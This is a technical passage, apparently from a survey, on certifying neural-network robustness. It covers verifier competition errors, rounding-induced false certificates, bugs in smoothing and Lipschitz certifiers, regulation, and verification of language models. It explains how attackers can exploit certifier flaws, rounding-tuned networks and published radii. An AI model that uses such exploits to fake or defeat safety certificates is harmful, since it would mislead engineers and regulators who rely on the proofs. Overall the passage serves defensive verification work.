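SobolBox, another competition entry, gives even less assurance. It spreads sample points evenly through the region, uses optimisation to push the network's outputs towards their extremes, and reports "unsat" (no counterexample exists) if the extremes it found satisfy the property. Its developer, quoted by Ladner and colleagues, calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", but they come with no stated probability of being correct. SobolBox never reports "unsat" for binary inputs, because a random search cannot prove that the property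 holds everywhere, though the same reasoning applies to its other searches. The competition rules accept an "unsat" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a search that merely finds no counterexample can earn as many points as a proof.

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) makes claims about future inputs by checking a random sample with a local robustness oracle, a procedure that decides whether the classifier is robust around one input. If a verifier finds all of 3,000 independently drawn inputs robust, then with 95% confidence at most about one in a thousand future inputs from the same source is not robust. Blohm and colleagues use a more general tool, an ε-net, which is a sample that contains at least one point from every sufficiently likely set in a chosen family. The sample size they need does not depend on the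 number of input dimensions, the number of classes or the learning algorithm. Such a result describes how often the classifier is robust, but it cannot certify a particular future input.

Zargarbashi and colleagues give an answer for each new input, but they control the error only on average. Their "proxy certificate" replaces the vote over many noisy copies of the input with a quick test, for example whether the top score on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They use a few unlabelled inputs to set the threshold so that the test approves a label changed by an attacker for at most a share α of future inputs.

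The calibration inputs are clean, but future inputs may be attacked. Zargarbashi and colleagues account for this by applying the smoothing bound to the failure rate itself. With α = 0.05, σ = 0.5 and radius 0.14, the simplest version of their method keeps the rate of false approvals on clean inputs with added noise below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or about 2.7%. The bound then ensures that no attack within the radius can raise the average rate above 5%.

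On ImageNet at these settings, the quick test certified 56.11% of images with one run per image, plus 50 runs to choose the label. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% with 2,000 runs. A combined system that used ordinary smoothing only when the quick test failed to certify an image certified 72.35% with an average of 829 runs.

Those savings come with a much higher error rate. At α = 0.05, up to 500 of 10,000 inputs could be falsely approved on average, compared with 10 for smoothing at α = 0.001. This bound is an average over possible calibration sets and inputs, so the error rate may exceed it for a particular set, class or type of input. The guarantee covers an attacker who chooses the worst change to a randomly drawn picture, but not one who can also search for a picture on which the quick test fails.

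| Method | What the probability ranges over | What it guarantees about one given input |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | The noise draws used to estimate the vote | No change within the radius alters the vote, except with probability α |
| Conformal mode of NNV and n2v | Inputs drawn from a chosen distribution on the region, and the calibration draws | Most changes are harmless, but the worst may not be |
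| Blohm and colleagues | Future inputs, and the sample of inputs checked | Nothing specific to that input |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | Future clean inputs, the calibration set and the noise | Nothing specific to that input, since the error rate is an average |
| SobolBox's "unsat" | No stated probability | No proof, only a failed search |

### Choosing a route

If an attack on the function that will actually be deployed finds no counterexample, the following steps narrow the choice:

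1. Decide whether the changes come from an attacker or from chance. If the concern is sensor noise with a known distribution, a conformal guarantee may be enough. If someone could search for the worst change, it isn't.
2. Check how many runs the product can afford per answer. If it can afford only one, a smoothing certificate will not apply to it, which leaves a verifier or a Lipschitz network.
3. Check the access. Without the weights, smoothing is the only one of the three main routes available.
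4. Write down the region. Ranges of physical quantities, relations between outputs and ℓ∞ boxes on large pictures all favour a verifier. For ℓ2 balls, smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the natural candidates.
5. If a verifier looks suitable, try it on a few dozen typical inputs. If most come back "unknown" with bounds far below zero, the team can retrain the network to be verifiable, replace it with a Lipschitz network or, if it can't retrain and an ℓ2 guarantee is acceptable, smooth the existing one.
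6. If smoothing is the choice, set α from the total number of runs that anyone could trigger, and draw fresh noise each time.

An exact verifier suits a small aircraft controller with five inputs because it can cover the controller's whole operating range before the first flight. For a large photograph classifier behind a provider's interface, smoothing is the only option, and users must accept an ℓ2 radius and pay for the queries. If a factory camera needs a certificate for every picture within a few milliseconds, a Lipschitz network is the best fit, even though it will certify fewer pictures than smoothing would. For a segmentation network too large for any verifier, a conformal analysis can estimate how ordinary sensor noise affects the labels, but the operator should not describe the result as protection against an attack.

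## Checking that a certificate can be trusted

The theorems behind certificates treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds almost every result. The network that runs therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out that rounding in either the network's calculations or the certifier's can make a certificate false. The certifier may also have ordinary bugs.

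### How rounding can flip a margin

Most networks store numbers in the float32 format, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The gap between neighbouring float32 numbers grows with their size. It is about 0.0000001 near 1 and 0.0625 near one million. Suppose the margin of "panda" over "wombat" is the sum

1,000,000 + 0.03 − 1,000,000 − 0.02,

which is exactly 0.01. A program that adds from left to right has to round 1,000,000.03 to 1,000,000, so it ends with −0.02 and answers "wombat". A program that cancels the two millions first gets 0.01 and answers "panda". Both follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

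Each neuron in a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. Graphics processors split these sums into pieces and add them in parallel, and the split can vary with the chip and the software. The numbers in an ordinary network are small, so the results usually differ only in the last few digits, and the label changes only if the margin is close to zero. But a complete verifier can prove a region safe even if its smallest margin is barely positive. According to Murray, Jia and Rinard were the first to show, in 2021, that such verifiers give false certificates. They found these certificates by searching for inputs almost exactly ε from the boundary between two labels.

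### What the verifier competition caught

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They scored the contest twice. The strict version required a counterexample to break the property on the evaluation machine, while the looser one allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The choice had a large effect on the number of answers they counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample:

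| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 |

Each tool's increase in wrong answers equals the drop in its credited proofs. SobolBox, for example, gained 382 wrong answers and lost 382 proofs. The looser test accepted more counterexamples, and these overturned other tools' "proved" answers. But the looser count is not necessarily more accurate. If the smallest margin in a region is 0.0000005, the network is robust there, yet the looser test would count an input with that margin as a counterexample, and a correct proof would lose points.

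The 2026 rules try to prevent this. Ladner and colleagues explain that the counterexample's input must now lie exactly in the stated region. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, without a graphics processor. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample overturns any "proved" answer. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools lose no points. Two tools can therefore still earn full points for opposite answers to the same problem. The reference run also rounds, so near the boundary every tool is judged against the same result, but that result may differ from the one exact arithmetic would give.

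Under these rules, eight of the 13 tools had answers counted against them:

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers | Where they arose |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP (reworded sentences), the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| Act | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
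| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These figures count both false proofs and "violated" answers that lack a valid counterexample. Agate's total seems to consist mostly of invalid or badly written counterexamples. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, attributes the poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples the tool wrote out. The safeNLP results are consistent with this, since Agate had 661 penalties and no accepted counterexamples, while the best tools found 662 violations. The bug may not explain everything, because on the power-grid benchmark Agate had 15 penalties and no other tool found more than six violations.

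A low count of wrong answers is also weak evidence of soundness. Nobody knows the true answer to most of the problems, so a tool loses points for a false "proved" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox answers "proved" when its search fails to find a counterexample, yet only two of its answers were counted against it. On the image generators, it got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

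On the vision transformer benchmark, Act, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 properties proved, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Act lost no points, but the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly every image on which an attack could find a counterexample, so the competition had little chance of exposing any errors in Act's other 77 proofs. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no errors counted against them in 2026, which is a good sign, but they too could have made errors that the competition didn't detect.

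### Tests with known answers

A test with known answers can expose a false proof even when no other tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, contains properties with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. A verifier that claims to prove one of these properties is unsound.

The 2026 version has 60 problems on two simple networks. α,β-CROWN proved 14, found counterexamples to 45 and had one answer counted against it. CORA also proved 14 but found no counterexamples and had no errors, as expected of a sound verifier with a weak search for counterexamples. NeuralSAT had eight errors. The organisers still scored these problems by comparing the tools' answers with each other, but they plan to explore scoring them against the known answers.

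Edoardo Manino built SAT ReLU from 100 random logical formulas with between 2 and 100 variables. Fifty are satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false values makes the formula true, and the other 50 are not. He turned each formula into a ReLU network, using a construction much like the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the right answer is known in advance. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly.

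SuperSimple, which only runs an attack and computes bounds, had 14 errors. Rounding is one possible cause. In a construction like this, a satisfying assignment makes the network's first output exactly 1, which is its threshold. If the true upper limit is 1 and the program computes 0.9999999, it will wrongly conclude that no satisfying assignment exists.

These tests check only the code they run, and both use networks built from simple, widely supported operations, so a perfect score is little evidence that a verifier handles attention layers correctly. Another check works on any network and takes little compute. The user runs the network on random inputs from the region and confirms that every neuron's value lies within the limits the verifier computed. A value clearly outside them means the verifier has a bug. Act includes a check of this kind.

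### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the two-neuron network in the earlier sections, the branch-and-bound proof had three final cases. In the case where both neurons are on, the margin is 2.5 − 2x1. The proof only needs to record a multiplier of 2 for the condition x1 ≤ 1, which gives a margin of at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The checker does this arithmetic with exact fractions, repeats it for the other cases and confirms that the cases cover the whole region. If a bug in the verifier's search produces a faulty step, the checker will reject it.

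Omri Isac and colleagues added proofs like this to the verifier Marabou in 2022. They reported that on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it almost always produced a proof, with little extra running time. The developers of NeuralSAT have since published their own method for producing proofs. The main drawback is that the proof needs an entry for every final case, so a run that ends with a million cases produces a million entries to store and check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof usually applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out errors caused by rounding when the network runs.

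### A certifier with verified code

Tobler and colleagues instead proved that the certifier's code is correct. They first examined Leino and colleagues' certifier for Lipschitz networks and found three flaws that an attacker could exploit.

One error was in the calculation of the Lipschitz constant. The program estimates how much a layer can stretch its input by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's weights and scaling it back to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 0.000000001 to the length before scaling. When the weights are very small, this addition is no longer negligible and makes the estimate too low.

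To exploit the flaw, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those in the next, which barely changes what the network computes. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

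Another bug made the program certify any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies on the boundary between labels. The third bug was a rounding error that produced a Lipschitz constant of 0 for extremely small weights, which made every input appear robust at every radius.

The replacement is written in Dafny, a language that lets programmers prove that code meets its specification. It uses exact fractions and approaches each layer's constant from above, so stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. It repeatedly multiplies a weight matrix by its own transpose, which squares the matrix's largest stretch each time. It then computes a crude upper limit, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and undoes the squaring by taking roots. For a 16 by 16 rotation, whose true constant is 1, the crude limit alone is 4. After 12 rounds, the result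 is 4^(1/4096), or about 1.0003.

This calculation took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but it only has to run once per network. Each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds. The verified program certified at most 0.30 percentage points fewer images than the original. Its main limitations are the long initial calculation and the narrow range of networks it can handle, which must be fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input). The CIFAR-10 network was only 57.7% accurate. The program's proof also assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

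### Allowing for rounding in the network

Murray, who also worked on the Dafny certifier, tested whether that last assumption matters. Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, so their safety margin might be large enough to cover rounding errors. For networks trained in the ordinary way, it mostly was. Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, a search found no test image whose certificate could be refuted by another stored image.

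Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to each neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the additions cancel almost perfectly, and they don't affect the Lipschitz constant. In float32 they cause the same loss of digits as the small sum above. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the exact-arithmetic certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within the radius that the running network labelled differently. The same change produced counterexamples to 370 certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss counterexamples.

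Increasing the Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can change an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the running network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray's method keeps the exact network's constant L and subtracts separate allowances for rounding. The certificate at radius ε requires

computed margin − L·ε − E(input) − E(ball) > 0,

where E(input) limits the rounding error in the margin at the original input and E(ball) limits it at every input in the region. The proof needs both because it moves from the computed margin to the exact one at the original input, uses L to reach another input, and then returns to the computed margin there. The method finds these limits layer by layer, adding each layer's new rounding error to the most that the layer could amplify the earlier error. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

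The allowances make some inputs impossible to certify. Before deployment, an engineer can make some of these inputs certifiable again by running the network in float64, a more precise format, and using the measurements to tighten the allowances. The table gives the share of test images certified, whether or not the network labels them correctly. Fashion MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

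| Images and ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 loss depends more on the task than on the network. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified radius on CIFAR-10. On a handwriting task where the norm was only 35 times the radius, a network of the same design lost 1.16 points.

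Murray's method rejected every false certificate the earlier searches had found, and certified nothing on the altered networks. It computed the CIFAR-10 network's constants in 19.5 seconds instead of many hours, and took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image. It couldn't certify any images in float16, a less precise number format. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python. The Dafny certifier has verified code but ignores rounding in the network, so neither fully guarantees that a certificate is correct.

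Verifiers that use bound propagation can prove far fewer images robust when they account for rounding. In Murray's tests, the GPU version of ERAN, an older verifier, proved 41.26% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified and robust when it ignored the network's rounding, but only 0.02% in its float32 mode, which accounts for that rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU.

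### How smoothing programs fail

The theorem behind randomized smoothing assumes perfect Gaussian noise. Suppose the input is a single number and the program stores noise to two decimal places. Noisy copies of 0.500 then always have a third decimal of 0, and noisy copies of 0.505 always have a third decimal of 5. A base classifier that outputs "panda" when the third decimal is below 5 and "wombat" otherwise therefore votes unanimously for "panda" on the first input and for "wombat" on the second. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the program certifies a radius of 1.9, although changing the input by 0.005 flips the vote. With true Gaussian noise, both votes would be almost evenly split.

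Floating-point noise is much finer, but the last digits of the sum can still contain information about the original input. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein showed that smoothing can give false certificates for this reason. If every possible input is a picture stored in whole colour levels, the program can round the noise to whole levels too. Adding rounded noise to such a picture gives the same result as adding exact noise and then rounding, so the rounding counts as part of the base classifier and the theorem still covers every stored picture. Rounding can also affect the calculated radius. Murray recounts that Jin and colleagues found certified radii that rounding had made slightly too large, with adversarial examples between the correct radius and the reported one.

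A poor random number generator can cause larger errors. If a program assumes σ = 1 but its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.9, the certified radius for a linear classifier is about 11% too large. Another common mistake is to start several parallel processes from the same seed, so they all produce the same noise. If 1,000 noise patterns appear 100 times each, a unanimous vote looks like 100,000 independent samples and gives a radius of 3.81σ, when the 1,000 distinct patterns support only 2.46σ. Pranav Dahiya and colleagues showed that an attacker who tampers with the random numbers can make the radius too large.

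Every choice requires fresh samples, not only the choice of candidate label. If an engineer tries four noise levels on an input and keeps the largest radius, the chance of a false certificate can reach 4α. If the engineer tunes the network on the same noisy copies that are later used to count votes, the count no longer estimates how the network responds to new noise.

Finally, the certified model may not be the deployed one. Compressing the weights, resizing pictures differently or replacing the denoiser creates a new base classifier with different votes. Leaving batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values, in training mode can cause a less obvious mismatch. The answer for each noisy copy then depends on the other copies processed with it, so the base classifier is not a fixed function. Deterministic certificates carry the same risk. Murray describes networks that Szász and colleagues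 built with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular order of addition or numerical precision.

Smoothing programs can also be tested on cases with known answers. For a linear classifier with two labels, the true radius is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. The certified radius should exceed that distance in at most a fraction α of runs, so a much higher fraction points to a bug in the noise, the counting or the formula.

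### A checklist for someone handed a certificate

1. Compare a checksum of the certified weights file with the deployed one. Check that the rescaling of inputs, the number format and any denoiser are the same.
2. Run the original input on the deployment machine and compare its scores with those in the certificate.
3. Ask whether the proof includes rounding in the network. If it doesn't, compare the proved lower limit on the margin with the difference between a float32 and a float64 run. This comparison does not replace a proof, but a limit of 0.2 is far more reassuring than one of 0.000001.
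4. If the network came from someone you don't trust, insist on a method that includes rounding, because good accuracy does not rule out a network built to exploit it.
5. For a "proved" answer, ask for a proof file and check it with a separate program. If there isn't one, run a strong attack and a second verifier that doesn't share the first one's code for computing bounds.
6. Ask how the verifier performed on SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU in the same version and with the same settings.
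7. For a counterexample, confirm that the input lies exactly inside the region and run it on the deployment machine.
8. For a smoothing certificate, ask for the vote counts, σ, α and the source of the random numbers, and recalculate the radius. Then repeat the vote with fresh noise from a different generator.

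## What a local certificate supports in a deployed system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. If an engineer has a checked proof that a network classifies every image within ℓ∞ distance 2/255 of one test photograph as "panda", the engineer can include that exact result in the safety case, along with the versions of the weights and software that the proof covers. The proof doesn't justify a claim that the network is robust, because the next photograph from the camera will almost certainly be more than 2/255 away from the test photograph.

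To extend the argument to inputs the system has not yet received, the engineer can either have the system certify each input as it arrives or use a random sample to estimate how often future inputs would be certifiable.

### Covering inputs that have not arrived yet

Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard use of a certificate as certifying each input when the deployed system receives it. The system acts on the label if the input is certified at the required radius and abstains otherwise.

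An attacker may already have altered the input, so the certified ball is centred on the altered picture instead of the original. The certificate is still useful because distance is the same in both directions. If the attacker moved the picture by at most r, the original lies within r of the altered picture, so a certificate of radius r guarantees that the attack did not change the model's label. For text, this symmetry can fail. If an attacker can only insert words, recovering the original means deleting them, so the certificate has to cover deletions.

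A system that abstains needs a fallback, such as a human operator or a slower and safer mode, and may use it often. At the rates Zargarbashi and colleagues measured for ordinary smoothing on ImageNet, a system that acted on every certified label would send 30% of its images to the fallback and still mislabel a fifth of the rest.

The statistical argument requires a random sample of the inputs the system will receive, and one that was not used to train or tune the network. If a verifier certifies 1,980 out of 3,000 such inputs, then with 95% confidence at least 64.5% of future inputs from the same source are certifiable. The claim no longer applies if the source changes, for example if someone installs a different camera. It also offers little protection against an attacker who can choose which picture to submit, because the attacker will pick one that the verifier can't certify.

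Sampling cannot support claims of very low failure rates. Even if all 3,000 sampled inputs pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, while aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. A proof over a whole operating range, like those for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, avoids this problem because it covers every input in the range.

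### Whether certificates make a model secure

Cullen and colleagues argued in 2025 that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security". Their first complaint is that a certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest input with a different label, which researchers often describe as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two distances are the same only if the input is clean and the model labels it correctly. The operator of a deployed system, unlike a researcher working with labelled test images, doesn't know whether those conditions hold. An attacker can alter a picture of a panda so much that the model labels it a wombat and the altered picture receives its own certificate.

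Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same label 75% of the time. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives this classifier a certified radius of 0.34 around every picture. They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on.

The argument for certifying at use time answers part of this objection, although Zargarbashi and colleagues did not write it as a reply. If the received picture has a certified radius of 0.5, either the original had the same label or the attacker changed it by more than 0.5. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker known to stay within the radius. The answer therefore depends on whether anything enforces that limit. The hardware may do so for a sensor with a known maximum error. The objection still applies to pictures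 uploaded by strangers, because nothing limits how much they can change a picture first.

Certificates can help an attacker. A published radius marks out a region with no adversarial examples, so an attacker can skip that region and start searching at its edge. Cullen and colleagues described attacks of this kind in 2024, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction has little downside, since a system can act on a certificate without displaying it. The attacker's gain is also limited, because knowing the radius makes adversarial examples outside the region easier to find but cannot create any inside it.

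An attacker can also use an attack the certificate doesn't cover, such as rotating the picture, making changes that are small under a different distance measure, or planting a hidden trigger during training. Certificates with larger radii, or for several distance measures, would leave the attacker fewer options. Cullen and colleagues also ask researchers to put radii in context, because a radius of 2 around a picture may contain every other picture in one dataset and none in another.

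Their last concern is what users are told. A company that hears "guaranteed" may drop its other protections, and the certificate then becomes "security theater". One reply is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but think complacency may cancel the benefit. Another reply is that certificates are still a tool for specialists, who understand the limits. They answer that specialists pass the results on to people who don't.

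The paper does not measure how users read certificates, so this part is a prediction. It seems plausible because a reader has to know a lot to interpret a radius. A developer can reduce the risk by stating the function, the region and the error rate wherever the word "certified" appears.

Cullen and colleagues also want buyers to have better grounds for choosing a method. They praise the verifier competition as a model but note that it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks. The tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 are all still verifiers or searches of the same general kind. There has been more progress on software quality, where certifiers with checked code or checked rounding theory are the sort of work the position paper asked for.

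### An aircraft-part estimator and a drug controller

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint study of formal methods for machine learning in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the test case was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

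The network outputs a number instead of a label, so robustness here means that the estimate stays within set limits when the sensor readings are slightly disturbed. Collins also supplied a version of this problem to the verifier competition. EASA reports that the project used formal methods and statistical techniques to produce concrete evidence on data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It adds that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. The study demonstrated a way of gathering evidence but did not amount to approval of the estimator.

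The medical case study *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) extends verification from one run of a network to a whole course of treatment. The network doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. It uses the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight to choose a dose every 12 hours. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. The verified safety property is that the drug concentration never exceeds a limit, however many doses the network gives.

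A neural network verifier can't prove this alone, because it analyses one decision at a time while the drug builds up over many. Sirman and colleagues therefore split the problem. In their model of the body, a single dose raises the concentration to a peak and then wears off. The peak is k times the dose, where k depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. The verifier Marabou has to show that every dose the network can choose satisfies

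current concentration + k × dose ≤ limit.

If the network meets the condition, one dose can never push the total concentration over the limit. The next dose comes only after the previous one has peaked, when the total is falling, so the same argument applies. The proof assistant Rocq checks this argument for any number of doses. The condition is linear in the network's input and output, as Marabou requires. Marabou checks it for all patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, within stated ranges of the other readings. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network must return a dose so small that the proof counts it as zero.

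The proof does not show that the treatment works, because a controller that never gave any drug would also keep the concentration below the limit. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate its dosing, since they wanted to demonstrate the method. They also warn that Rocq accepts Marabou's result without a proof it can check, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole argument.

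The model of the body is a larger limitation because it treats the body as a single volume and assumes that patients swallow the drug. Doctors give vancomycin through a drip for infections outside the gut, because the gut absorbs very little of it. The constant k also has to stay correct during treatment. One example is a patient who absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour, eliminates it at 0.1 per hour and has a distribution volume of 50 litres. If the concentration is 15 milligrams per litre and the limit is 20, the largest permitted dose is about 323 milligrams. If the kidneys then eliminate the drug at half the original rate, the left side of the condition rises to 20.5 and the dose no longer satisfies it. Kidney damage, which the system is meant to prevent, would therefore undermine the proof's assumptions.

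The theorem's formal statement also has a gap. It allows a patient to start with some of the drug already in the blood, but its running total includes only the doses the controller gives. The gap looks repairable, since the condition Marabou checks uses the full concentration. No proof checker could have reported the gap, because the proof is correct for the total as defined.

### What aviation and EU rules ask for

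EASA has published a good deal since the Collins study, but none of the material described here makes formal proof compulsory. According to slides by Cofer (2023), the Collins project aimed to have formal methods proposed as an "anticipated means of compliance" for certain certification objectives, which would make a proof one way to satisfy an objective. EASA published its second concept paper on AI in March 2024. A separate research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, contributed to that paper and covered the robustness of models and of learning algorithms. EASA lists a drone version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance problem among that project's three test cases.

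In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed AI specifications. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June EASA (2026) published a draft of its third concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user may not be present.

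In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists "robustness testing" as evidence for AI assurance, along with data management, performance monitoring and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. It suggests that regulators ask how an applicant verified that a model meets its robustness properties, but does not prescribe a method. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. An applicant with a proof must therefore still persuade the regulator that the property proved and the input region covered are relevant.

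The EU's AI Act also covers many uses outside aviation. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as safety components in transport, robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring and the sorting of job applications. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must also take measures against adversarial examples. The article does not require formal verification, and a developer can try to comply through testing, monitoring and backup systems.

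EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments to the EU's AI rules in June 2026. The amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. In aviation, those requirements take effect through the sector's own law, and EASA describes its November 2025 proposal as a response to them.

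### Language models

Robustness is harder to certify for text than for images because text changes in whole words, and a single word can reverse the meaning. "The patient is not allergic" and "the patient is now allergic" differ by one letter, and two sentences with the same meaning may share no words. This makes specifications especially hard to write for text, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of changes in meaning.

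Trying every rewording soon becomes impossible. If ten words in a sentence each have five synonyms, the sentence already has more than 60 million versions. Researchers therefore usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model. They define a box containing the embeddings of all the allowed rewordings and prove that the label stays the same throughout the box, so one proof covers every combination.

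The safeNLP benchmark applies this idea to two classifiers of about 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. The proofs don't cover the much larger model that produces the embeddings, so a rewording can still change the answer if that model maps it outside the box.

In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) verified transformers for a form of fairness. They trained an embedding that places gendered words such as "male" and "female" very close together, then trained classifiers on 1994 US census data to predict from a sentence about a person whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each sentence, they searched for the largest ℓ∞ radius at which zonotope bounds could prove that the prediction stays the same. They counted the sentence as fair if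 that radius was at least 0.0003, the distance that covers the related words.

| Task | Transformer blocks | Accuracy | Sentences certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Income prediction | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Toxic comment detection | 3 | 95% | 50% |

The income scores come from only 50 sentences, which the paper describes in one place as held out and in another as drawn from the training set. The drop from 90% to 12% may mean that the deeper network is less fair or that its bounds are looser. Chen and colleagues count both cases as failures. They also moved the gendered words together before verification, which is a legitimate way to build a fairer model and makes the proof easier. The property covers only word substitution, so a model could satisfy it and still use a person's occupation as a stand-in for gender.

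Other work has moved closer to general language models. The method in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) covers only encoders, the part of a transformer that reads text and can classify it, for example by sentiment. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) reported results for BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and generates text. The property for GPT-2 was that its most likely next token, out of 50,257 words and word fragments, stays the same when its internal representation of the text changes slightly.

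The GPT-2 figures depend on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54% of 50 samples at radius 0.002. Raising it to 2 lowered that share to 40% but removed the false certificates that the tests had found across both models. The tests then found no errors in 450 checks on 150 different samples. However, the multiplier was chosen because it passed such tests, and 150 samples without errors are compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. These certificates therefore give weaker assurance than those from a verifier with a soundness proof.

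Even a sound proof of this kind would cover only one token in one context, but whether an answer is harmful depends on what its many tokens mean together. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* states that current solvers and bound methods apply only to small networks, though it predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

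### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending formal verification to advanced AI systems as a whole. In the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof.

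Vancomycert has the same structure on a small scale. The equations for absorption and elimination are the world model, the concentration limit is the specification, and Marabou and Rocq together act as the verifier.

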